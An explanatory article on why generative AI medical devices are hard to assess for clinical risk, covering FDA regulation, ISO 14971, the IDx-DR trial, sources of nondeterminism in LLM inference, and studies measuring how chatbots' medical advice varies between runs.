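# Why generative and foundation models are hard to assess for clinical risk

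## How is the risk of a medical device assessed?

A generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces new content, such as text or images, instead of choosing an answer from a fixed list. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Many models are both, but a product built on a foundation model doesn't have to write free text. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave an example in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. The same foundation model could be used in both a program that identifies tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the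 pathology report.

The tumor program can return a simple label, which a pathologist can mark right or wrong. The chatbot's output is open-ended, meaning nobody can list its possible values in advance. Regulators developed their methods for pumps, implants and, later, software that returns labels, so those methods are hard to apply to generative models in medicine.

### When software is a device

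The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. Software for diagnosing or treating disease can meet that definition even when it has no hardware of its own, unless Congress has excluded it. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), Congress has excluded software for running a clinic's administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping patient records, and transferring or displaying certain data. It has also excluded some programs that advise clinicians, provided that, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

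Regulating software as a medical device was a contested choice. Until the late 1980s, the devices the FDA regulated were physical objects. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), a law article that opposes regulating software this way, quotes a witness who told Congress in 1986 that the agency seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan". A 1987 draft policy brought some standalone medical software under the device rules, where it has stayed.

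The assessment depends heavily on the device's intended use, meaning the use the manufacturer describes in its specifications, instructions and other information. This typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the user and the setting. A chatbot for booking appointments can fall outside the device rules, but the same chatbot is covered if its maker offers it for diagnosing chest pain. Intended use also determines which patients and tasks the manufacturer's tests must cover. The FDA warned in 2024 that uncertainty about the limits of a generative product's output can make its intended use unclear, and that the agency may then struggle to decide how risky the product is and which requirements apply.

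The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices belong to Class II and reach the market through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use a De Novo request. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must supply clinical evidence. Kim reports that 96 percent of more than 1,200 authorized AI devices went through 510(k), and considers equivalence a hopeless test for machine learning. The worry is reasonable, but the comparison with the older device also includes performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a pathway designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing.

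### From hazard to harm

Whichever route a manufacturer takes, it needs an orderly way to work out what could go wrong. The usual one is ISO 14971, an international standard that the FDA and its British counterpart, the MHRA, both accept as the main guide to risk management, according to the review *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*. The standard, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It prescribes a process but leaves manufacturers to set the acceptable level of risk, in advance and in writing.

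The manufacturer first identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as electricity, a sharp edge or an infectious agent. It considers both the intended use and misuse that it can reasonably foresee, such as a nurse reusing a single-use syringe. A hazard can injure someone only if they are exposed to it, so the manufacturer then traces the events that could lead to exposure, which the standard calls a hazardous situation, and the ways that situation could cause injury.

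A companion guide works through an electrical example. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reprints it in full. A wire carrying 220 volts runs beneath the cover of a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01), it falls off the wire (0.10), the user switches the device on in a way that puts voltage on the bare wire (0.10), and the user removes the cover (0.10). Multiplying the four gives P1, the probability of the hazardous situation, which is 1 in 100,000. The user may still not touch the wire. P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to a given harm, and the guide puts it at 0.10 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. The probability of each harm is then

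P = P1 × P2

which comes to 1 in a million for discomfort, 1 in 10 million for a burn and 1 in 100 million for death.

The manufacturer rates severity on a separate scale, for instance one with five levels from temporary discomfort to death. It can then plot each harm on a grid of severity against probability and compare it with the criteria it has already set. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer looks for ways to control it, in a set order of preference. For example, if a software failure could make a ventilator force too much air into a patient's lungs, the best remedy is a blower that cannot produce dangerous pressure. The next best is an over-pressure valve, and the last is an instruction to use only the manufacturer's own breathing hose. The manufacturer then judges the remaining, or residual, risk by the same criteria. If it is still too high and no further measure is practicable,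 the manufacturer may weigh it against the expected medical benefit, but never against commercial advantage. The analysis can be reopened at any time in response to reports from actual use.

These calculations need probabilities. A part that wears out has a failure rate, but a software error is a systematic fault, which causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs arises and otherwise stays hidden. The guide that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints lists software failure among the cases where probability is hard to estimate, and acknowledges that experts have no agreed method for quantifying systematic faults. For such cases, it recommends judging the risk by severity alone and concentrating on preventing the hazardous situation or the harm. The standard was therefore already hard to apply to software long before anyone proposed a medical chatbot.

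Diagnostic software complicates the assessment further because it causes harm through the information it provides. A missed diagnosis is a hazardous situation that leads to harm only if nobody catches the mistake in time. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, point out that the usual accuracy scores don't account for the different clinical consequences of a missed disease and a false alarm. In their calculations, a tenfold change in the assumed ratio between those two risks could raise the overall risk by as much as 196 percent. A risk estimate therefore requires an error rate, but an error rate alone is not enough.

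### The IDx-DR trial

Manufacturers usually get their error rates by testing a fixed version of a device on a representative sample of inputs, against known right answers and preset pass marks (device-style validation). A clear example is IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The software is now called LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. It analyzes two photographs of each eye and returns one of three results: more than mild disease detected, more than mild disease not detected, or insufficient image quality.

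Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the IDx-DR software after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes. Three expert readers graded these images without seeing the software's results, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer. For 819 participants, the team had both a usable grade from the readers and a disease result from the software.

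| | Experts: more than mild disease | Experts: no or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: detected | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR: not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that a test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5 percent. The official results are slightly different, at 87.2 and 90.7 percent, because they come from a statistical model the team specified beforehand. For specificity, the model corrected for the extra high-risk patients the team recruited partway through to get enough cases.

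IDx-DR exceeded the pass marks of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. But the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below 85, and the formal hypothesis test was designed only to rule out a sensitivity under 75 percent. Another 40 participants had no expert grade, and sensitivity would have dropped to 80.7 percent if the software had been wrong about all of them. The FDA granted the De Novo request in April 2018, making IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

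An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the clinical study's stricter reference standard and partly to its less selected group of patients. Routine use can be harder still. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sensitivity and specificity both fell when the analysis included patients with missing or unusable images.

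The 25 missed cases do not amount to 25 injuries. In its decision summary, which the firm Innolitics reproduces under the title *IDx-DR*, the FDA treats false negatives as the main risk but notes that retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening gives further chances to find it. In ISO 14971's terms, the trial measured a large part of P1, and the FDA argued from medical knowledge that P2 was low.

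### Four assumptions

The result of such a trial carries over to later patients only if several things hold that the design takes for granted.

Patients differ in many ways, but a sample of several hundred can reasonably represent later patients, partly because IDx-DR limits its inputs. It accepts only digital color photographs of the retina, at or above a minimum resolution, from a single model of camera, and part of the software is dedicated to rejecting inadequate pictures.

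The method also assumes that someone can list the possible outputs and mark each one right or wrong. IDx-DR can give only two disease results or a refusal, so the FDA needed only three entries in its table of risks: a false positive, a false negative, and an operator who fails to supply adequate images. The device's intended use helps to keep the list short. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. The trial did not count these as errors, because the device is intended for retinopathy and its label warns against relying on it for anything else.

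The assessment also assumes repeatability, meaning that the same input gives the same output. IDx's team checked this in a separate study of 24 people, each of whom went through the whole imaging procedure 10 times, with three operators and two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 of them, and one of the 10 results differed for the remaining person. That difference may not have come from the software, since every round used fresh photographs. The FDA describes non-generative models as generally reproducible, which is why a trial can run each patient's images once and count the result.

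Finally, the version in use has to be the version that passed the test. An outside contractor locked IDx-DR before the trial and denied the company access to it until the data were final. For later improvements, the company gave the FDA a protocol stating how large a change would require a new 510(k) submission. The Congressional Research Service describes US device regulation as a whole as evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same afterwards.

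A foundation model that returns a label from a fixed list can still meet these conditions, but a chatbot that takes and returns free text may meet none of them. The FDA addressed this problem in a discussion paper of August 18, 2026. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, presents the paper as a basis for discussion, not as guidance or a change of policy. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports the agency's reasons for distinguishing generative devices from others, including open-ended inputs, variable outputs and change over time. In a passage quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency accepts that evaluation methods developed for software with "bounded inputs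 and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative devices, because they may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical.

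## Why can the same prompt produce different answers?

The IDx-DR trial could rely on repeatability, but most LLMs are non-deterministic: they can give different outputs for an identical input. One patient might ask a chatbot how often to take a painkiller and read "every eight hours", while another types the same words a minute later and reads "every six hours". When both answers come from the same version of the model, the difference is called run-to-run variation. Developers introduce some of this variation on purpose. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and can persist after a developer has switched off the deliberate part.

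### Drawing one token at a time

To produce an answer, an LLM takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. To turn the scores into probabilities, it uses the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the formula favors high scores. The software then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities.

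Suppose a chatbot has written "Take one tablet every" and only three continuations have a realistic chance of coming next. For simplicity, each dosing interval counts as a single token here.

| Continuation | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight hours | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| six hours | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| twelve hours | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

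The chance that two runs agree is the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. At temperature 1 that is 0.55² + 0.33² + 0.12², so two runs give the same interval about 42 percent of the time. Agreement rises to 57 percent at temperature 0.5 and about 99 percent at 0.1. Testing can easily miss unlikely answers. If "twelve hours" is the harmful answer, a test that runs this prompt once at temperature 1 will miss it 88 percent of the time.

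Drawing a different token can change the rest of the answer, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. After the model writes "every eight hours", it is likely to limit the patient to three tablets a day, but after "every six hours" the limit is more likely to be four. The two answers can then give different warnings and advice about seeing a doctor, each consistent with its own beginning.

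Small chances of divergence also add up. If two runs that have matched so far had a 99 percent chance of matching at each new token, they would still be identical after 200 tokens, or roughly 140 words, only 13 percent of the time. Consistent with this, Microsoft warns its customers that a higher limit on output length generally makes responses less deterministic. Many of the differences would be harmless changes of phrasing that leave the advice the same.

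Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes one such setting, top-P, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.8, the software would keep "eight hours" and "six hours" and discard "twelve hours". The setting removes unlikely tokens whether or not they are correct, so it helps here only if "twelve hours" is wrong.

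Low temperature settings have drawbacks, even in medicine, where they might seem safest. Google Cloud recommends starting at 1.0 and suggests raising the temperature if responses are too generic or too short, or if the model keeps generating text without stopping.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Google Cloud describes responses at this setting as only "mostly deterministic", although greedy decoding should produce the same text from the same prompt every time.

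Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The second 4 is lost in the same way, leaving a total of 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 makes 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but an LLM performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order can change the last digits of a score.

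In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same numbers every time. The post showed that the changing order is not mainly caused by the GPU's many cores finishing in an unpredictable sequence, which is a common explanation. But multiplying the first row of a matrix by another matrix on its own gave different numbers from multiplying it along with all the other rows.

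The second result matters because servers process many users' requests together, in batches. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, known as kernels, split long sums into pieces so that all the cores have work, and they may split them differently for a small batch than for a large one. A patient's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Other users' requests affect the answer only by changing the rounding, and no information passes between users.

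The rounding usually makes no difference, because the same token still has the highest score. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the text can diverge from that point on.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

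Both versions are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted differences in wording, not errors. It also used only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 can't be generalized. Still, it shows that output at temperature 0 on an ordinary server is much less repeatable than device testing assumes.

Software that returns a label does the same kind of arithmetic, but rounding errors are a much smaller problem for it. A program like IDx-DR makes one final decision per patient, and a rounding error can change it only if the score is almost exactly at the cutoff. A generative model makes 1,000 decisions to write a 1,000-token answer, and if a rounding error changes any of them, it also changes the input to all the later ones.

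### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. The change slowed generation, however. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved version, about 60 percent longer than the standard software.

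Other developers soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs, and its competitor vLLM has a batch-invariant mode. According to *Vosti* (2026), neither is completely reliable. Both modes still produced mismatched scores when the researchers varied the batch size and other details that a server changes as it runs, such as whether it processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored work from an earlier one. A mismatch may not change the text, but it could change the outcome of a near-tie.

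*Vosti* also defines a whole system as deterministic if every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and state of the random draw computes the same scores, down to the last bit. The definition does not require temperature 0. A computer's random numbers follow from a starting number called a seed, so a system that always computes the same scores can repeat an answer even at temperature 1 if it starts from the same seed.

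*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that the outputs could differ between them. Calculating with 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated these differences, but 32-bit numbers take up twice the memory of the 16-bit numbers the paper also tested. A manufacturer could therefore validate a model on one kind of GPU, install the same model on another, and get different answers to some of its own test cases.

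Determinism can also slow a server for everyone who shares it. *LLM-42* (2026) ran 11 requests at once, only one of which required a deterministic answer. The server had to process the whole batch with the slower kernels, and its output fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification, and seldom for live services. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the slowdown by keeping the standard fast kernels and controlling the size of the batches they receive, with padding where necessary. It processed 15 to 324 percent more text than batch-invariant methods while still giving repeatable answers. A manufacturer now seems able to avoid numerical variation if it accepts some loss of speed, at least when it runs the model itself.

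### Hidden context and changed versions

Even with perfect arithmetic, two people who type the same question could get different answers. A chatbot usually sends the model much more than the user's message. The input can also include the manufacturer's instructions, documents from a search, notes from earlier conversations and the results of tools, such as a lookup in the patient's record. If any of these differs, the model receives a different input even though the user sees the same prompt.

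Some of this variation is desirable. A chatbot with access to medical records should give different advice about painkillers to a patient with kidney disease. But an irrelevant or outdated document can also change an answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and strongly recommends checking those files for anything that could influence its behavior. The warning mainly concerns instruction files for AI agents, but the same caution seems sensible for a folder of clinical guidelines. A tester who records only the question and the answer cannot tell whether a difference came from the model or from its documents.

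The model may also have changed between two runs. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a product could start using a different model without any change to its own code. OpenAI has offered a partial safeguard called the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current combination of model and server settings. If the fingerprint changes between two runs, the developer knows that something on OpenAI's side has changed.

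### Which controls can a manufacturer use?

A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can choose the temperature, seed, hardware and kernels, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. A manufacturer that rents a leading model over the internet has far fewer options, and providers are removing the temperature setting.

Some models can reason, working through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-P from their requests whenever reasoning is on. Customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither has a usable temperature setting. They can turn it off in some of the company's smaller models.

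Anthropic states in the documentation for its programming library that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature except the default of 1.0, and that even a temperature of 0 did not make results fully deterministic. Anthropic's *Release notes* also warn that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can fail with an error if it sets the temperature.

Google is also removing the temperature setting. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, its interface ignores the temperature, and future models will return an error if a request includes one. The October rerouting therefore also cancelled any temperature that a customer had chosen for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An error would arguably be safer for a medical product than a setting that silently stops working, because the manufacturer would notice it. For more determinism, Google suggests writing explicit rules into the model's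 instructions. Such rules can make one answer much more probable, but they cannot guarantee that the model will give it every time.

Seeds are only a partial substitute. Google Cloud still lists a seed setting, with examples for older Gemini models, but promises only a best effort to repeat the response. Microsoft describes its seed setting in almost the same terms. OpenAI's seed was likewise meant to give "mostly deterministic" outputs, and the company may be phasing it out. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the company's newer interface has no seed and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

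In practice, a manufacturer that builds on one of these services cannot count on getting exactly the same answer twice. It has to send each test prompt several times to learn the range of possible answers.

### How much is a repeatable answer worth?

Determinism, where available, is most useful for testing and for investigating accidents. Suppose a patient takes an overdose after following a chatbot's advice. A saved transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but not why. If the system is deterministic and the manufacturer has kept the full input, the model version, the settings and the seed, investigators can reproduce the answer exactly. They can then remove one document or instruction at a time from the input and see whether the error disappears.

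On an ordinary server, investigators might send the prompt again and receive safe advice. They couldn't tell from that result whether the dangerous answer comes up one time in three or one time in 10,000. A correct answer after an attempted fix may also be due to chance. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that differences due to batching alone can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark (a reusable set of test cases with a defined scoring method) if the testers don't allow for them.

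The errors of a deterministic LLM are systematic faults, like those of conventional software. Known failures are therefore easier to study, but unknown failures are no less likely, and their probability is still hard to estimate.

Determinism doesn't make an answer correct, either. In the dosing example, suppose six hours is the right interval. At temperature 1, the chatbot gives the right answer about a third of the time, and at temperature 0, it tells every patient who sends that prompt to wait eight hours. A consistent error is easier to catch before release because a single test of that prompt will reveal it, but if nobody tests the prompt, everyone who uses it gets the wrong advice.

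*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues against making LLMs deterministic at all. There is a good case for at least testing them with sampling on. A single fixed answer hides the substantial probability the model gave to two other intervals, and that spread can warn a tester that the model has no firm basis for its choice. Testing at temperature 0 is also misleading if the product will run at temperature 1, because patients will receive answers that never came up in the test. A manufacturer can use repeated sampling to find out what the model might answer and exact replay to investigate a particular failure.

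Finally, a deterministic model can still be sensitive to wording, because a reworded prompt is a new input with new scores. Suppose a second patient asks the same dosing question in slightly different words, and the score for "eight hours" falls from 2.0 to 1.6 while the score for "six hours" rises from 1.5 to 1.7. At temperature 1, the probability of "eight hours" falls only from 55 to 41 percent. At temperature 0, the first patient will always read "eight hours" and the second will always read "six hours", though they asked the same thing. Repeating either prompt 1,000 times would not reveal this inconsistency, so a manufacturer has to test many wordings of each question, even when the answer to each wording is repeatable.

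## How much do medical answers vary from run to run?

In the spring of 2025, Landon, Savage and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave six AI models the same four hospital cases, running each case five times per model (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, 2025). They chose decisions on which doctors themselves differ. In one case, a 72-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat has just had a bleeding ulcer sealed, and her doctor must decide whether to restart the drug before she goes home. Restarting too early could reopen the ulcer, but waiting too long could allow a stroke. The other cases concerned a blood transfusion, a discharge despite a slightly worse kidney test, and a substitute blood thinner around a procedure.

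The team used the models' public websites with default settings and started a new conversation for each run. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, all five runs gave the same recommendation. In six, one run differed from the other four, and in the remaining six the runs split three to two, the most even split possible with five runs. Grok 3 was inconsistent on all four cases, while OpenEvidence, a product trained on biomedical literature, was consistent on all of them.

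The researchers wrote for Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that six human clinicians would probably disagree about such cases too. They were more surprised that the same model often gave different answers to the same case on different runs. The general-purpose models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and five runs are too few to rank them.

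### Three measures of consistency

Agreement between runs is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. Five runs make ten pairs, of which six match if the answers split four to one and four match if they split three to two. In the Penn study, pairs of runs agreed 75 percent of the time on average across the 24 combinations.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which at least one run differs from the others. It is 50 percent for the same data. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Order* that the flip rate also depends on the number of runs, because every further run is another chance of a different answer. Suppose a chatbot recommends the emergency department 90 percent of the time and home care otherwise. Two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one disagreement is 41 percent in five runs and 65 percent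 in ten. The flip rate will therefore be higher in a study with ten runs per case than in one with three, even if the models are equally consistent.

The strictest measure counts only the cases that a model answers safely in every one of k runs. If pᵢ is the chance of a safe answer to case i, the expected share among n cases is

pass^k = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

With k = 1, this is the ordinary mean score. Higher values of k show differences in consistency that the mean does not. Suppose two chatbots each give safe advice 90 percent of the time. The first is always safe on 90 of 100 test cases and always unsafe on the other 10. The second has a 10 percent chance of giving an unsafe answer on every case. Over ten runs, the first is safe every time on 90 percent of the cases, and the second on only about 35 percent.

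If each patient asks once, both chatbots give about 100 unsafe answers per 1,000 patients, so the mean is a fair guide to the total. The difference between the chatbots matters for finding and fixing the errors. One pass through the test set reveals all 10 of the first chatbot's bad cases, while each pass with the second reveals about 10 unsafe answers, mostly on different cases from the pass before.

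Real models fall between these extremes. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, sent 50 telephone triage scenarios to GPT-5.2 ten times each and asked it to choose one of five levels of urgency. Its mean accuracy was 66 percent. It was right in all ten runs on 28 scenarios, wrong in all ten on 12, and right in only some runs on the other 10. If its chance of being right had been 66 percent on every scenario, it would probably have been right in all ten runs on no more than one.

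Those 10 inconsistent scenarios fully account for the 20 percent flip rate, so GPT-5.2 must have given the same wrong level all ten times on each of the 12 failures. Most of its errors were over-triage, which means advising more urgent care than the case needs. Under-triage, advising less urgent care than it needs, is usually more dangerous.

### When a different answer changes the care

Runs can differ in content as well as wording without causing harm. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly wrote exercise plans for the same people. The plans varied least for patients whose condition left few suitable options, and most for a healthy adult who could safely follow many plans. A test that counted every change of wording or exercise as a failure would penalize the model for harmless variation.

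The most useful studies therefore test whether a difference between answers would change what the patient does. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) submitted 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. Respiratory physicians compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had produced them.

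| Pairs of answers, out of 150 | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice in substance | 141 | 134 | 127 |
| Difference that could change the patient's actions | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Contradictory advice | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Major triage inconsistency | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The last row overlaps with the others. It counts pairs at least two levels apart on a five-level scale of urgency, or pairs in which one answer recommended emergency care and the other home or routine care. These differences barely affect the mean scores. Grok 4.1 gave clinically acceptable answers to 74 percent of the questions in the first round and 72 percent in the second, although 23 of its 150 pairs differed in ways that mattered. The researchers could not see whether the companies had altered the models or their settings between the rounds, so some of the differences may be due to such alterations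 rather than run-to-run variation.

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, avoided most of this problem by sending all their requests on one day, August 15, 2026. They gave six models the same 50 cases in Chinese, three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same triage in all three runs for 78 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol for 94 percent, and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, for 96 percent.

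Half of the cases, 25 in all, were emergencies. Four of the models recommended the emergency department in every run of all 25. Kimi 3.0 failed to do so at least once in one case, and Claude in three. Claude answered each case three times and made five such errors in 75 responses, so for at least two of those three patients, one run recommended emergency care and another did not.

One of Claude's answers particularly worried the two urologists who reviewed it. A 58-year-old man with diabetes had a low fever, with numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue. Claude suggested that he visit a clinic "today or tomorrow" and go to the emergency department only if he got worse.

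Newer models can be less consistent than older ones. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 45 real descriptions of symptoms through 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right in some runs and wrong in others on 11 percent of the cases, compared with 44 percent for the later o4-mini-high. The difference partly reflects an improvement, because o4-mini-high was wrong in all ten runs on only 9 percent of the cases, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

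GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also less consistent when they reasoned before answering. For GPT-5.1, kappa fell from 0.89 without reasoning to 0.69 with it. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Kopka and colleagues then tried to combine the ten answers into one. A majority vote barely changed accuracy. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised it by an average of four percentage points, because most errors were over-triage. But this looks dangerous, because the set contained only two emergencies and GPT-5 missed them in two or three of 20 runs. Taking the least urgent answer would have kept at least one of those two patients away from the emergency department.

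### Drugs, orders and diagnoses

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM system meant to find unsafe prescriptions in Britain's National Health Service. The system reviewed each patient's medication ten times, and a second LLM scored the reviews. Only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent scores, with a standard deviation below 0.1. The second LLM's own scoring varied about a fifth as much as the system's reviews did, so it can't account for most of the spread.

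Variation is more serious when a model can act on its own advice. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested AI agents that order tests and drugs in a simulated patient-record system. An agent using Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 placed an order in at least one of five runs for 43 of 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the orders it placed differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured.

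The benchmark missed much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, it gave every run the same failing mark, although the agent had done materially different things. The models tested were small and failed most of the tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about leading models. The scoring weakness would affect any model, because a single pass-or-fail mark cannot distinguish a missing order from a wrong dose.

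Disagreement between runs can also serve as a warning. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that runs each case five times and measures how closely the diagnoses agree. With a strict agreement threshold, the system kept 49 percent of cases for automatic handling, and 98.9 percent of those diagnoses were correct. With ten runs, accuracy rose to 99.6 percent, but the share of cases kept fell to 46 percent. The method cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as GPT-5.2's 12 failures in the triage test.

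### The same patient in different words

Patients rarely describe the same illness in the same words. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hager and colleagues in which phrasing changed the performance of clinical LLMs by 8 to 50 percent and the order of the information changed it by 5 to 18 percent. Those figures are for older models, but *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared triage advice from LLMs with physicians' judgments, found that even strong models still change their recommendations when the patient's text varies in clinically irrelevant ways.

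Some of these changes would have happened without any rewording, so a tester first needs to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, measured this by sending 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature 0. The answers differed in two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4 percent). If swapping the patient's gender changes the triage much more often than that, the swap is the likely cause. The rate is approximate because the repeated test ran on a different company's servers from the main experiment.

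Cai and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health changed its recommendations for borderline cases when family or friends played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care.

The broadest of these tests measured the worst failures as well as average performance. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 690 medical scenarios. Many contained deliberate complications, such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's demographic group. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1.

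| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.00 |

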